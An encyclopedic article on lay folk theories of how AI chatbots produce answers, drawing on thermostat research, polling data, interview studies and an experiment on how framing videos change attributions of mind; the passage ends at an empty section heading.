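# Folk theories of where AI systems come from and what they do

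## What a folk theory is, how chatbots are made, and how beliefs are measured

Folk theories of artificial intelligence are the informal explanations that people without specialist knowledge give for how AI systems work, who builds them and what the builders want. For example, someone might think that a chatbot looks up its replies in a database, that a human types them, or that the company keeps a stronger version for itself. The subject grew after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, when many people with no background in computing began to talk to a program without being able to see how it worked.

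Researchers study these explanations because they affect what people tell a chatbot, how much they trust its replies and which rules for AI companies they would support. The evidence ranges from long conversations with a dozen people to polls of several thousand, and much of it comes from the United States.

### Folk theories, mental models, errors and conspiracies

In *Two Theories of Home Heat Control* (1986), the anthropologist Willett Kempton called an explanation "folk" when a social group shares it and its members learn it from daily life or from each other. He called it a "theory" when it uses abstractions that also apply to similar cases, so that people who hold it can predict what will happen and decide what to do.

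Later writers agree on little beyond that. *The Algorithm and the User* (DeVito, Hancock and colleagues, 2018) collects four definitions from anthropology, cognitive science and human-computer interaction (the study of how people use computers). All four treat the knowledge as informal, but they differ over whether a folk theory has to be causal or intuitive. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) uses "folk" to describe a way of explaining, so even a scientist who dismisses chatbots as "just autocomplete" has a folk theory. Most studies of the public use the term only for the beliefs of people without specialist knowledge, which is more useful for comparing lay beliefs with how the systems are engineered.

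A mental model is narrower than a folk theory. It is a person's internal picture of a system's parts and how they connect, good enough to predict what an action will do. Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026), in *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, use the example of a refrigerator, whose controls anyone can work without understanding the cooling cycle. Folk theories also include ideas about the builders' motives. A user who thinks that a social media company's interests run against her own has a folk theory of the company that a diagram of the software would not capture. DeVito, Birnholtz and colleagues, in *How People Form Folk Theories of Social Media Feeds*, make the same distinction in a footnote, describing a mental model as a functional blueprint and a folk theory as a looser set of guiding beliefs about the whole system.

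A simple factual error, such as thinking that Google makes ChatGPT, lacks this structure, and one sentence can correct it. People tend to reinterpret corrections to fit their folk theories. Kempton cites research by Michael McCloskey in which students did this with the lessons in formal physics courses and kept their everyday theory of motion.

A conspiracy belief is the belief that a small group secretly acts for its own benefit against the public. It can be part of a folk theory, but most folk theories do not involve such a group. A suspicion of secrecy is not always a conspiracy belief. AI companies do keep some information from their users, including ordinary details, so someone who suspects a company of secrecy may be right.

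### Two theories of the thermostat

Kempton identified two folk theories of home heating. He drew on interviews with 30 Michigan households about energy in general, and then on 8 interviews with 12 people that focused on comfort and thermostats.

On the feedback theory, the thermostat senses the room temperature and switches the furnace on and off to hold it steady. The furnace runs at one speed, so a higher setting makes it run longer but no hotter. On the valve theory, the dial controls how fast heat flows, as a tap controls water. One informant, a well-educated man whom Kempton calls Bill, compared the dial to a car's gas pedal. When he felt cold, he would turn it up high to get a lot of hot air quickly, then turn it down again.

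Heating engineers accept the feedback theory, but the valve theory is common. Two of the 12 informants held it in full and at least 3 more held it in part. In a Welsh study of 38 new houses, 62% of residents thought a cold house would warm up faster with the thermostat on full. Kempton estimated from limited evidence like this that 25% to 50% of Americans used at least part of the valve theory.

More surprisingly, the valve theory works well. It implies that people should turn the heat up when the weather turns colder, and in many houses they should, because draughts and uneven heating leave some rooms cold. It implies that a high setting helps when you come home to a cold house. This is also right in practice, because clothes, skin and walls stay cold after the air has reached its target, so a person feels warm sooner if the air overshoots for a while. The valve theory also correctly implies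 that a lower setting at night saves fuel. One informant's husband, reasoning from the "correct" feedback theory, wrongly concluded that the furnace would burn up any saving in the morning, when it had to reheat the whole house. To see his mistake, he also needed a theory of how a house loses heat at different temperatures, which the feedback theory does not supply.

The valve theory has drawbacks too. It encourages people to adjust the thermostat constantly, and they waste energy if they forget to turn it back down. Kempton didn't recommend persuading people to give up the theory because he thought the balance of benefits and drawbacks was unclear. If everyone adopted a simple feedback theory, some would lose their reason for turning the heat down at night, and he judged that this loss would far outweigh the gain.

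In Kempton's study, people's theories are linked less strongly to their behaviour than to their talk. Kempton had automatic records of thermostat settings from 26 houses in New Jersey. In one, the settings changed at waking, at mealtimes and at bedtime, which fits the feedback theory. In another, somebody adjusted the dial nearly every waking hour, which fits the valve theory. But he had not interviewed the people in those houses, and he noted that the second household might just have been arguing about the temperature. Theories also don't guide people who leave the dial alone. *Revisiting home heat control theories through a UK care home field trial* followed radiator settings in 47 flats for a year, and residents in about a quarter of them made few or no adjustments.

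Two details are directly relevant to later research into AI. Bill called himself ignorant about thermostats just before he laid out a complete theory with predictions and operating rules, so people who say they don't know how something works may still have a theory of it. The interview questions also led him to work out a partial feedback theory to explain his parents' furnace, but the belief didn't last. Seven months later he told Kempton, "I discovered it for the moment, but later forgot it."

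The thermostat example may make folk theories look better than they are, though. A thermostat user wants only warmth at a reasonable price and notices within an hour whether their approach worked, but someone who accepts a false answer from a chatbot may never find out. A chatbot user's folk theory can therefore fail for a long time without prompting the user to revise it.

Before chatbots, researchers studied folk theories of algorithms mainly through social media feeds, where hidden software decides which posts a user sees. In *First I “like” it, then I hide it*, Eslami, Karahalios and colleagues (2016) identified 10 folk theories of Facebook's feed among 40 users. DeVito, Birnholtz and colleagues found that people build such theories from several sources and often combine more than one. According to Cohen et al., Taina Bucher argued that people's perceptions of an algorithm help shape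 what it does.

### How a chatbot works

Judging folk theories about chatbots requires an accurate account to compare them with, and Lin gives a compact one. The program behind a chatbot is a large language model, which is made in two main stages.

In the first, engineers collect a very large body of text and cut it into tokens, pieces about the size of a word or part of a word. Given any run of tokens, the model outputs a probability for every token that could come next. Training automatically adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. If the model gave that token a probability q, the penalty is −log q, which is zero when q is 1, about 0.7 when q is 0.5, and about 4.6 when q is 0.01. Training lowers the average penalty across the whole body of text. Nobody writes rules for grammar or a list of replies. The finished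 weights hold a compressed, lossy version of the patterns in the text. Models sometimes reproduce passages word for word, especially famous ones and boilerplate, but most output recombines patterns from many sources.

After this stage, a model continues text but does not yet behave like an assistant. So the company trains it further on examples of requests paired with good replies, and on people's judgements of which replies are better (reinforcement learning from human feedback). This takes a lot of human labour. OpenAI, for example, hired workers in Kenya through a subcontractor to label offensive passages. The further training changes the same weights that hold the model's knowledge and skills, so Lin rejects the picture of a neutral core under a removable filter. The model was not neutral before this training either, since the original text had its own slants and gaps.

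The public uses a product built around the model, and the company makes more choices in building it. When someone types a question, software first assembles a longer text from the company's instructions (which the user normally does not see), the conversation so far, and any other material the product supplies. The model turns this text into probabilities for the next token, and a selection rule picks one, sometimes the most likely and sometimes a less likely one for variety. The software adds the chosen token to the text and runs the model again, repeating this until the reply is complete. A separate filter may check the reply before it appears on the screen. The same procedure produces both true and false statements. A falsehood that a model presents as fact is usually called a hallucination.

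The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 shows why it matters where in this chain a behaviour arises. In the official app, filters on the company's servers interrupt or overwrite replies about topics such as the 1989 Tiananmen protests. Some of the censorship is in the model's weights, which DeepSeek has published. Outside groups have retrained or edited them so that the model answers questions on these topics.

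Many chatbots can also search the web. The search results go into the assembled text, and the model continues from there. Lin reports that retrieved material improved the factual accuracy of GPT-4, an earlier OpenAI model, by 32.6% to 49.0% on a set of test questions called FreshQA, with no change to the model itself. Whether a chatbot "looks things up" depends on the product, the settings and the question, so researchers who mark that answer simply wrong in a survey are describing the model without its search tool.

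A model's weights stay fixed while people chat, so it does not learn from a conversation as it happens. It can use earlier parts of the conversation as long as they still fit into the assembled text. The company may also store logs or notes about the user and feed some of them into later conversations, and it may use logs to train a future model.

Chatbots change every few months, so a belief that was accurate last year may be out of date. In *Adaptive Folk Theorization as a Path to Algorithmic Literacy on Changing Platforms*, DeVito (2021) made a similar point about social media, where users have to keep re-evaluating their theories because the platforms keep changing.

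### What each method can show

Focus groups let researchers hear people work out explanations aloud. Li, Kim and Lou (2026), in *Into the black box*, used them to study chatbots and found that people form theories by interpreting terms they have heard, such as "machine learning", drawing conclusions from their own sessions with a chatbot, and making analogies with familiar objects. A poll with fixed answers would have missed this. But members of a group hear one another, so one confident speaker can influence what the rest say, and the number of people who voice an idea is weak evidence of how common it is.

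Individual interviews avoid the influence of a group, and giving participants a task can make vague answers more specific. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Users' Mental Models of Generative AI Chatbot Ecosystems*, had 21 people go through a hotel booking with ChatGPT and with Google's Gemini, then draw where their data went while thinking aloud. Participants had to decide, for example, whether to draw an arrow from the chatbot to the hotel company, and the interviewer could ask about that choice. Surprisingly, people had simpler and more uniform pictures of ChatGPT, which passed the booking to an outside company, than of Gemini, which stayed within Google's own services, and they trusted the ChatGPT arrangement more. With only 21 participants, this pattern needs testing elsewhere.

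DeVito, Birnholtz and colleagues used cards for the same purpose. Their 28 participants sorted the factors they had mentioned into a model of their feed. If asked whether the model was accurate, the interviewers said they did not know. They then handed over cards with factors the participant had not mentioned, such as celebrity status or location. This step is informative but risky because, as in Bill's case, a prompt can create the belief it was meant to uncover. Another limitation is that the participants were aged 19 to 25 and came from in and around one university.

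People's words can also mislead researchers about what they believe. CNTI, a research centre for news and technology, reports in *Where Information Comes From* that its interviewees lacked words for how chatbots handle language, so they used "thinking" and "reading". Someone who says ChatGPT "thinks" may believe it has a mind, or may just not have a better word.

Only a survey with a sound sample can estimate what share of a population picks a given answer. In *What's the Folk Theory?*, French and Hancock (2017) used a method that falls between a survey and an interview. They asked 3,375 people for metaphors of Facebook's News Feed and of Twitter, then used statistics on two further samples of about 1,500 each to see which metaphors cluster together.

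Experiments answer two questions that the other methods cannot. The first is whether a person's theory works. Popowski and colleagues showed 1,250 people a feed of political posts ranked by one of 25 algorithms, without describing the algorithm, and asked which of two new posts it would rank higher. Participants did best when the algorithm followed a single familiar concept and applied it much as they would, even if a large language model did the ranking. When any of those conditions failed, their accuracy fell to near chance, even with algorithms as simple as counting terms. Kempton tested a theory by whether it predicts, and this experiment scores those predictions. It covers only one narrow task and does not show that people can predict a chatbot.

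Researchers also study what causes a belief. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute to Them*, a 2025 experiment, varied how language models were introduced to participants. One script described them as machines and explained next-word prediction step by step, while another presented them as companions. The presentation changed which mental capacities people attributed to the models. An experiment of this kind cannot easily show whether the change outlasts the session, or whether participants were partly repeating what they had just heard.

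### Guesses, careless clicks and loyal answers

A poll figure looks like a count of believers. Several other kinds of respondent contribute to it.

Most polls on how AI works use forced choice, where the respondent must pick an answer from a fixed list. Someone who has never wondered how a chatbot produces its replies still has to choose something, and the poll records that choice as a belief. People who guess honestly pick whichever option sounds most plausible, so their guesses inflate support for familiar answers more than for strange ones.

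Careless respondents click without reading, usually to finish quickly and collect a reward. *Dealing with Careless Responding in Survey Data* (Ward and Meade, 2023) reviews ways to prevent and detect this. The problem is worst in opt-in polls, which recruit people through channels such as banner ads and social media instead of selecting them at random (Pew Research Center, *Online opt-in polls can produce misleading results*). Pew's *Assessing the Risks to Online Polls from Bogus Respondents* (2020) compared six online sources with more than 60,000 interviews in total. It found that about 4% to 7% of respondents in the widely used opt-in sources were bogus, and that they tended to give positive answers rather than answering at random. The distortion can be much larger among adults under 30. In a 2022 opt-in survey by Pew, 12% of them said they were licensed to operate a nuclear submarine.

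Screening for bogus respondents helps less than one would hope. *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (Pew Research Center, 2026) tested three methods, and one of them, matching respondents against voter files, made the estimates worse because it removed genuine people.

In expressive responding, a respondent understands the question but, to show loyalty or anger, gives an answer they don't believe. *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?* (Peters, 2026) cites political research by Schaffner and Luks on this habit, and gives the example of American conservatives who called Barack Obama the antichrist but did not behave as if the end times had come. Peters lists ten attitudes that could lie behind the sentence "ChatGPT is conscious", including pretence for gain, saying what seems to be expected, showing allegiance to a group, playing along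 in imagination, half-belief and full belief. All ten produce the same survey answer, but they differ in whether the person goes on to reason and act as though the statement were true.

For random clicking, unlike loyalty, simple arithmetic gives the size of the distortion. Let p be the true share of people who hold a belief, and let a share c of respondents answer at random among k options. The attentive respondents, 1 − c of the total, choose the option at the rate p. The random ones choose it at the rate 1/k. The observed share s is then

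s = p(1 − c) + c/k, which gives p = (s − c/k) / (1 − c).

In a 2025 survey for the Searchlight Institute, reanalysed in *How do people think AI works?* (2026), 6% of American adults chose the answer that a human in the background writes each chatbot reply. The question had four options, so k = 4.

| Share answering at random (c) | Implied true share (p) |
|---|---|
| 0% | 6.0% |
| 4% | 5.2% |
| 7% | 4.6% |
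| 10% | 3.9% |
| 18.7% | 1.6% |
| 24% | 0% |

At 10% random answers, more than a third of the apparent believers vanish. At 24%, all of them do.

The 18.7% row comes from an easier question in the same survey, about what chatbots do. On that question, 14% of respondents chose one of three absurd options, such as playing video games or managing spreadsheets. Someone clicking at random among the four options would pick an absurd one three times in four, so if random clicking explained all 14%, c would be 14% × 4/3, or 18.7%. The absurd options drew 5%, 5% and 4%, about as even a split as random clicking would produce. But some of those respondents were surely confused, since 42% of the sample had never used a chatbot, so 18.7% is better read as an upper limit on c. The true share who believe in the hidden typist would then lie between 1.6% and 6%. The survey's stated margin of error, 3.2 points,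 covers only sampling error, not random clicking or confusion.

The formula assumes that careless respondents choose evenly among the options, but the Pew results show that they do not always do so. If a fraction r of them choose the option in question, c/k becomes c × r. On a yes-or-no question, if 6% of the sample is careless and all of them say yes, r is 1 and the poll shows a 6% "belief" that nobody holds. A 6% share of careless respondents is within Pew's range for ordinary opt-in polls.

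Careless answers also create false links between beliefs, a problem that the methodological paper *Careless Responding* says most psychologists still underestimate. Suppose 10% of respondents answer two agree-or-disagree questions at random, and 2% of the attentive ones hold each belief, with no connection between the two. Then 37% of people who agree with the first statement will also agree with the second, compared with fewer than 5% of those who disagree with the first. One belief appears to lead to the other, but only because some respondents answered at random.

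Rare beliefs therefore need more than one poll question. If researchers ask about the same belief twice, with different wording and the four options reshuffled, someone who clicks at random picks the target answer both times only one time in sixteen. If 24% of respondents click at random, those who pick the target answer by chance make up 1.5% of the sample instead of 6%, while consistent believers are still counted. Repetition does not remove loyal answers, because loyal respondents are consistent too. A better check for those is to ask about something that follows from the belief. A person who really thinks that somebody types each reply should expect long waits at busy times and hesitate before telling a chatbot a secret.

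## How people explain where a chatbot's answers come from

Most American adults think that a chatbot's reply exists somewhere before anyone asks for it. The best evidence is an August 2025 poll of 2,301 adults by the Searchlight Institute, a US think tank, and the polling firm Tavern Research. The pollsters weighted the answers to match the national population and released the whole dataset, which *How do people think AI works?* analyses. About 30% of the respondents used chatbots at least sometimes.

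| Question | Answer | Share |
|---|---|---|
| How do AI systems learn to write? | They read huge amounts of text | 39% |
| | Programmers wrote rules for how to write | 33% |
| | People typed in answers to millions of questions | 23% |
| What does a chatbot do when it answers a question? | It looks up the exact answer in a database | 45% |
| | It guesses which words should come next | 28% |
| | It follows a script of prewritten responses | 21% |
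| | A human in the background writes the answer | 6% |
| What does "hallucination" mean? | The AI makes things up | 51% |
| | The AI creates images in its mind | 21% |
| | Too many questions have overwhelmed the AI | 18% |

On the second question, 66% of respondents chose the database or the script, both of which imply that the reply is stored before the user types anything. On the first question, 56% chose rules or typed answers, which imply that people put the knowledge in deliberately. At least 22% of the sample must have chosen both kinds of answer (66 + 56 − 100). Together, these answers form a coherent theory in which somebody entered the material and the chatbot fetches it. Both parts are wrong, because most replies are not written in advance and nobody decides most of what a model picks up from its training text.

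A person can also understand what a chatbot is trained on but misunderstand how it produces replies. On the first question, 39% of respondents chose "huge amounts of text", but only 28% chose next-word guessing on the second, so at least 11% chose the former without the latter. They may think the chatbot stores the text it was trained on.

Random clicking hardly affects answers this popular. If 10% of respondents had clicked at random, the true share for the database would be 47% instead of 45%. Guessing by people who didn't know the answer is a bigger concern, because many respondents had never used a chatbot and might have assumed that it looks up answers, as many familiar computer systems do. But regular users answered almost exactly like everyone else, with 44% choosing the database and 27% choosing next-word guessing. So guesses by people who had never used a chatbot do not explain the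 result, and regular use does not seem to teach people how chatbots produce replies.

Use and education mattered more for the question about learning. College graduates and frequent users were more likely to answer that chatbots learn from huge amounts of text, older respondents leaned towards rules written by programmers, and Gen Z respondents answered correctly most often. One possible reason is that people hear outside the chat that companies train models on books and websites, but nothing in the chat shows how the model uses them.

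### The same theories in 2023

Users had given similar accounts two years earlier. For *"It's a Fair Game", or Is It?*, Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2024) interviewed 19 chatbot users in 2023, nearly all of whom used ChatGPT, and had them draw what happens to a message after they send it. Eight described what the researchers call a "super searcher", a system that picks keywords out of the message, searches the internet or a database, and combines what it finds.

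Four people could hardly explain where a chatbot's answers come from. One described the process as "some kinds of magic I don't know", and another said she had never thought about it before. Six described a single trained model that produces the reply word by word according to probability. The researchers call this the "stochastic parrot" model, after a phrase that critics use for programs that string words together without understanding them.

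All six of them had technical backgrounds. Three other people with technical backgrounds did not hold this model, and two of those three were among the four who saw magic. The sample is too small to tell us much about the public, but general technical knowledge seems to help people form this model without being enough on its own.

Seven of the eight super searchers were wrong, because they were using the GPT-3.5 version of ChatGPT, which did not search the web. The eighth used Microsoft's Bing chat, which did. Their theory has since become more accurate because many chatbots now run web searches. One participant's 2023 drawing, in which the system breaks up the message, looks for keywords and combines the results, is a fair sketch of what happens when they do.

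### The database and the script

The database theory is still wrong about what a model contains, since its weights are not a list of questions and answers. Web search makes the theory partly true of the product, but the poll option is wrong even then because it includes the word "exact". The model writes its own reply from the search results and can misstate them.

The lookup theory misleads people most when they ask obscure questions. Suppose someone asks for court cases that support a legal argument. A database with no matching case would return nothing, so someone who holds the theory would take a list of case names as proof that the cases exist. But a language model without search can produce plausible names whether or not such cases exist. The theory also wrongly explains false replies, since it implies that somebody entered a bad record and that the other records may be fine.

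In interviews by CNTI, weekly chatbot users in the United States and India applied the theory to chatbots that do search. Most took the presence of linked sources as proof of accuracy. They typically opened the list of links or hovered over it and judged the reply by the names of the sites, without clicking. One American saw no need to click because "you can always double check if you want to". They therefore didn't check whether the model had reported the linked page correctly, which is where an error is likely to occur.

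When these interviewees did check, they most often asked a second chatbot. Two chatbots may repeat the same mistake if their companies trained them on overlapping text from the web, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than it would be if each chatbot were a separate library. Other interviewees told the chatbot to use only "verified" or "evidence-based" references. In a chatbot with web search, this may change which pages the software retrieves, but it does not make the reply match them.

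The script theory fits older programs such as automated phone menus and early customer-service bots, which chose among replies that someone had written. Many people met those programs first. Current products still contain some fixed text, such as stock refusals and the company's hidden instructions. But scripts cannot explain how a chatbot answers a question that nobody has asked before. People who believe the theory also tend to see every shocking reply as company policy, because they assume that someone wrote it and someone else approved it.

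### Rules and typed answers

Programmers write the software around a model, but they do not code rules for how it writes. The belief that they do makes faults look easy to fix, as if someone could stop a chatbot from inventing facts by finding the responsible rule and changing it. No such rule exists, but the company can train the model further or reword its instructions. Either change can fail or have unintended side effects.

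The theory that people typed in the answers is most accurate about the second stage of training, which relies on human-written replies and human ratings. Some of Zhang's participants had a more detailed version and thought the system saved replies that users had rated highly, then reused them when someone asked a similar question. One supposed that human reviewers labelled old replies as good or bad and decided which ones the system could reuse.

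The researchers note that this resembles reinforcement learning from human feedback. In that process, however, a rating slightly shifts the model's weights instead of adding the reply to a store of approved ones. The shift affects replies to many other questions, including ones no rater saw. People who imagine a store of approved replies may therefore conclude that a person has checked the answer to their question, when at most someone has checked answers to similar questions.

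### The hidden human

The least popular theory, at 6%, is that a person writes each reply, and random clicks may account for much of that support. According to *How do people think AI works?*, support was fairly even across demographic groups, which is weak evidence of random clicking. A theory that people pick up from experience or from each other would probably be more common in some groups, as the belief that chatbots follow programmers' rules is among older people, whereas random clicks would be spread more evenly.

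A milder version of the belief in a hidden typist appears in Zhang's interviews, where one of the 19 interviewees, the man who used Bing chat, assumed that humans helped generate the replies. His belief didn't keep him from telling the chatbot many of his memories of a brother who had died. This complicates the idea that people who believe in a hidden typist would reveal their belief by keeping secrets from the chatbot, although he may have imagined people supervising the system rather than typing the replies.

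The theory that a hidden person writes a chatbot's replies is true only in that human labour goes into training. Company staff may also review some chats afterwards. Three of Zhang's participants worried about such reviews by OpenAI's staff, which is reasonable, but they were worried about someone reading their chats, not writing the replies. Long replies on almost any subject appear within seconds at any hour, which is evidence against a human writer. People who still believe in one may expect that person to use judgement, for example by noticing that a user is in danger and calling for help.

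### Reading and guessing

The two answers that the pollsters counted as correct can also mislead. "Reading" suggests that the reader understands and remembers the book. CNTI's interviewees often assumed that a chatbot had "read" and "understood" the pages it linked to, so its summary must be faithful. A model also usually can't trace a statement from its training back to the source document.

When the training text points overwhelmingly to one continuation, the model gives it nearly all the probability, so its reply to a common factual question can be right almost every time. "Guessing" suggests something close to chance, and someone who takes the word literally might dismiss a chatbot that would have served them well. The word also doesn't help them tell which replies to doubt. As with Kempton's thermostats, a true but thin account of the mechanism needs a second theory to be useful. For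 chatbots, that theory would cover where errors are most likely, such as obscure subjects, recent events and exact references.

### How people build an explanation

Li and colleagues' focus groups help explain why these theories are so common. Participants discussed where the chatbot gets its knowledge and how it works, what it is like, and what they expected of it. They drew on terms, their own sessions and analogies, and other studies give examples of each.

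Technical terms mislead people because most are ordinary words. The clearest case in the Searchlight poll was "hallucination", which 21% took to mean that the AI creates images in its mind. "Machine learning" suggests that the machine learns from its conversations as a person would. One of Zhang's participants thought that ChatGPT had built a personal model of her, and another avoided sharing her account in case somebody else's messages spoiled hers.

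Engineers use "black box" for a system whose workings nobody can inspect, but a participant in the hotel-booking study by Wang and colleagues drew it as a separate place to which the chatbot sent his details. "My information is going in the black box", he said, and he wondered whether it would stay there or come out.

Using a chatbot is an unreliable way to learn where its answers come from, because a session shows only the replies. The participant who believed in a personal model had good reason to, since ChatGPT's replies to her improved markedly within a conversation. They improved because the software sends earlier messages back to the model along with each new one, but she could not have told the two explanations apart from the replies. A correct date also looks the same whether the model produced it from its weights or from a web page. This fits the poll's finding that regular users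 were no better than others at explaining replies.

People also use chatbots in different ways, so they see different evidence of how they work. For *Testing, Socializing, Exploring* (2024), Belghith, Mahdavi Goloujeh and colleagues let 24 children aged 10 to 14 use ChatGPT freely in small groups at a science museum in April 2023. The children sometimes tested what it knew and could do, sometimes treated it as a peer, and sometimes were mainly curious about the jokes, poems and essays it produced. A child who asks for sums will see mistakes that a child who chats about her day will not. The researchers had introduced ChatGPT to all of them as a chatbot that "can hold conversations just like humans", so the children already had some idea of what it was.

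People use analogies to explain what the first two leave out. *Discursively negotiating AI*, a text-mining study of online communities, uses the term "anchoring" for the way people attach an unfamiliar thing to a category they already have. Users in those communities represented chatbots as, among other things, a "creative partner" and a "technology of power". One of CNTI's Indian interviewees called them "nothing but a library". People expect a library to hold many points of view and librarians not to make up books, which may be why several interviewees expected a chatbot's summary of many sources to be neutral.

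AI products themselves encourage people to compare chatbots to search engines. In an August 2025 survey, Pew Research Center found that 65% of US adults at least sometimes come across AI summaries in their search results, and 45% see them often or extremely often. In a YouGov poll of 1,500 adults a month earlier, 15% said they used platforms such as ChatGPT or Gemini to look for information, rising to 45% among those who used AI three or more times a week. When someone types a question into the same search box as before and gets an answer above the usual links, it is natural to assume that the AI looked it up. The lookup theory may therefore reflect where people encounter AI more than their ignorance of it.

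### Who fetches the answer

In 21 interviews about hotel booking, Wang and colleagues found four mental models, which differ in the chatbot's role relative to its parent company. Even people who agree that an answer is fetched may disagree about who fetches it, a difference that a poll about mechanism misses.

| Mental model | What the participant pictures | Held for Gemini | Held for ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
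| Key player | The chatbot handles the booking itself, with data from the parent company | 4 | 0 |
| Medium | The chatbot is a window, and the parent company does the work behind it | 4 | 0 |
| Representation | The chatbot and the parent company are the same thing | 4 | 0 |
| Agent | The chatbot passes requests straight to the booking service, and the parent company plays no part | 9 | 21 |

The first three models affect trust because they determine whether a company's reputation carries over to its chatbot. A woman who held the medium model thought that Google, not Gemini, had produced the hotel options, and she was fairly relaxed about her card details because she trusted Google. Under the representation model, both trust and distrust of Google carried over to Gemini. One participant was comfortable with Gemini because she knew Google, while another refused to give it payment details because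 of Google's record on privacy. People who held the key-player model saw Google and Gemini as separate, and one supposed that Google had stricter data rules than Gemini.

All 21 participants used the agent model to explain ChatGPT, which the researchers attribute partly to a logo. ChatGPT showed the icon of Expedia, a travel company the participants knew, so they could see where their request went. Gemini showed a Google Hotels icon, but most participants did not notice it or thought of it as part of Google. The researchers consider all four models incomplete or inaccurate.

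Twenty of the 21 participants had privacy concerns about Gemini, compared with five about ChatGPT, and the researchers connect this to people's simpler picture of ChatGPT. That probably isn't the whole explanation, because nine participants drew the agent model for both products, and eight of them had concerns about Gemini but only three about ChatGPT. Something else must have made the difference. It may have been Google's reputation, or that ChatGPT sent them to Expedia's own site to finish the booking, which is how people were already used to buying a hotel room.

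### What a five-minute video changes

If people build their theories from words, chatbot sessions and analogies, a good explanation at the right moment might replace a bad theory. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* reports the closest test of this idea, an experiment with videos. In November 2024, the researchers recruited 470 US adults without specialist knowledge of AI or computing and randomly assigned them to four groups. Three groups each watched a different video of less than five minutes, and the fourth watched no video.

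The videos had the same narrator, introduction, conclusion and short account of how language models learn from data, and differed only in the main part. The machine video explained how a model generates text, the tool video covered the tasks that models are good for, and the companion video described models as possible social partners with intentions. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 how far language models have each of 40 mental capacities, such as remembering things, having intentions or feeling tired.

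The companion video raised the average rating to 2.76, compared with 2.40 in the other groups. Ratings rose for cognitive capacities (5.00 against 4.47) and emotional ones (2.15 against 1.62), but not for physical ones such as tiredness, which stayed near the bottom of the scale. The video mentioned five of the 40 capacities, but the effect remained when the researchers excluded those five, so viewers had done more than repeat what they heard.

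People who had just watched the machine video, which explained next-word prediction, credited language models with about as much mind as people who had watched no video. But they felt more positive about language models (4.98 against 4.48) and more confident about getting the models to do what they wanted (5.15 against 4.70). Trust in the output differed reliably only between the tool video (4.77) and the companion video (4.31), with the other two groups in between.

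The researchers also asked people how sure they were of their ratings. Viewers of any video were surer than non-viewers (4.95 against 4.47), even though two of the three videos had not changed the ratings. Five minutes of explanation made people more confident in roughly the beliefs they would have had anyway, which is a concern for anyone who plans to correct the public's theories with short videos.

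In August 2025 the researchers repeated the experiment with 604 new participants, and the companion video again raised the ratings. This time participants also answered eight hard factual questions, each with two possible answers, with help from a fictitious chatbot called Theta. Half of Theta's replies were wrong, and half contradicted themselves. One question was whether it is possible to scuba dive at the sunken city of Port Royal. In one version of the reply, Theta began with yes and then wrote that diving there is completely banned. The researchers measured reliance by how often a participant's final answer matched Theta's.

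On average, people agreed with Theta about 75% of the time, and which video they had seen made no detectable difference to that rate. They agreed much less often when a reply contradicted itself (62%) than when it was consistent (85%). Contradictions had a stronger effect on viewers of the machine video, who agreed with 57% of the inconsistent replies and 87% of the consistent ones.

The machine video made people more vigilant, but only in a limited way. People did not rely on Theta less when it was wrong. They agreed with 80% of its wrong replies and 71% of its right ones, perhaps because the correct answers ran against common belief, and the researchers did not find a reliable effect of correctness on reliance. A typical hallucination is fluent and consistent, so the extra caution would not catch it.

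Using Theta also changed some beliefs. Among people who had watched the companion or tool video, those who did the quiz before rating language models gave lower ratings for cognitive capacities than those who rated them first. In the tool group, the average was 4.79 for those who did the quiz first and 5.33 for those who did the ratings first. But Theta was wrong half the time, and a good chatbot might have the opposite effect.

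Participants did not have to say, before or after the video, how they thought a chatbot produces its replies. It is therefore unclear whether someone who thought the replies came from a database would give up that theory after watching the machine video, or would keep it and see next-word prediction as how the database's answers are put into words.

### Whether knowing more changes trust and use

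Education researchers usually use "AI literacy" to mean more than knowing how AI works. Duri Long and Brian Magerko, whose definition Belghith and colleagues use, describe it as a set of competencies for judging AI critically, working with it and using it as a tool. A person can have some of these without others. CNTI's interviewees had little idea how chatbots work, yet many checked replies on legal matters against government or law-firm sites because a mistake there would harm them.

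Experience with chatbots is a poor guide to whether someone understands them. In the Searchlight poll, 49% of users and 52% of non-users knew what a hallucination is. The 3-point gap could easily be chance, because the margin of error for a comparison between two groups is at least twice that for the full sample. But the result rules out any large advantage for users, which is worrying because they are the ones who receive the false statements. CNTI found a similar pattern. Well over half of the interviewees remembered getting inaccurate information from a chatbot at least once, but few could describe a specific case, and the errors had not put them off using chatbots.

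Part of the reason may be that people can respond to a chatbot's errors. The interviewees gently corrected it and asked again, while many were much harsher about mistakes and slant in the news media, where they could do nothing about them. The database theory may also contribute, because it treats an error as one outdated entry. Several interviewees worried mainly that the information was old, and several of the errors they noticed were outdated information, such as last year's football schedule.

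Language models can memorise parts of their training text, so if a company trains on users' chats, one person's details could in principle appear in a reply to somebody else. Only three of the 19 participants in Zhang's interviews raised this risk themselves. The interviewers explained it to the other 16, and 12 of them remained unconcerned. Most of the four who became more worried had already thought of users' messages as training material.

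| What the participant thought happens to users' messages | Heard the explanation | Became more concerned |
|---|---|---|
| The company uses them as training data | 7 | 3 |
| The company uses them only to judge the quality of replies | 8 | 1 |
| Unclear | 1 | 0 |

The numbers are far too small to prove anything, but the pattern makes sense. If someone thinks messages serve only to score replies, their theory includes no way for a message to leak. Two participants who held this view told the interviewers they found the risk hard to imagine. Explaining a risk probably has to start with correcting the theory that makes it seem impossible.

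Knowing how a chatbot works had mixed effects on trust in the video experiment too. The machine video left trust in the output about the same, improved people's feelings about language models, and made them quicker to reject a reply that contradicted itself. The video that described a useful tool produced the highest trust. This agrees with the University of South Carolina's *AI Global Public Opinion Tracker* (2025), in which nearly half of Americans preferred AI that solves technical problems efficiently to AI that imitates human conversation and empathy. This evidence suggests that a company that wants more trust would do better to present its chatbot as a tool than as a friend.

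People can also use AI without trusting it much, which makes it hard to infer trust from use or use from trust. In a national poll by Quinnipiac University (2026), 51% of American adults said they had used AI tools to research topics they were curious about, while trust in AI remained low. People seem to manage this by relying on AI selectively. One of CNTI's American interviewees relied fully on chatbots only for things they did not care much about, and for everything else knew enough to judge the reply.

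## Belief in a mind or a spirit inside the chatbot

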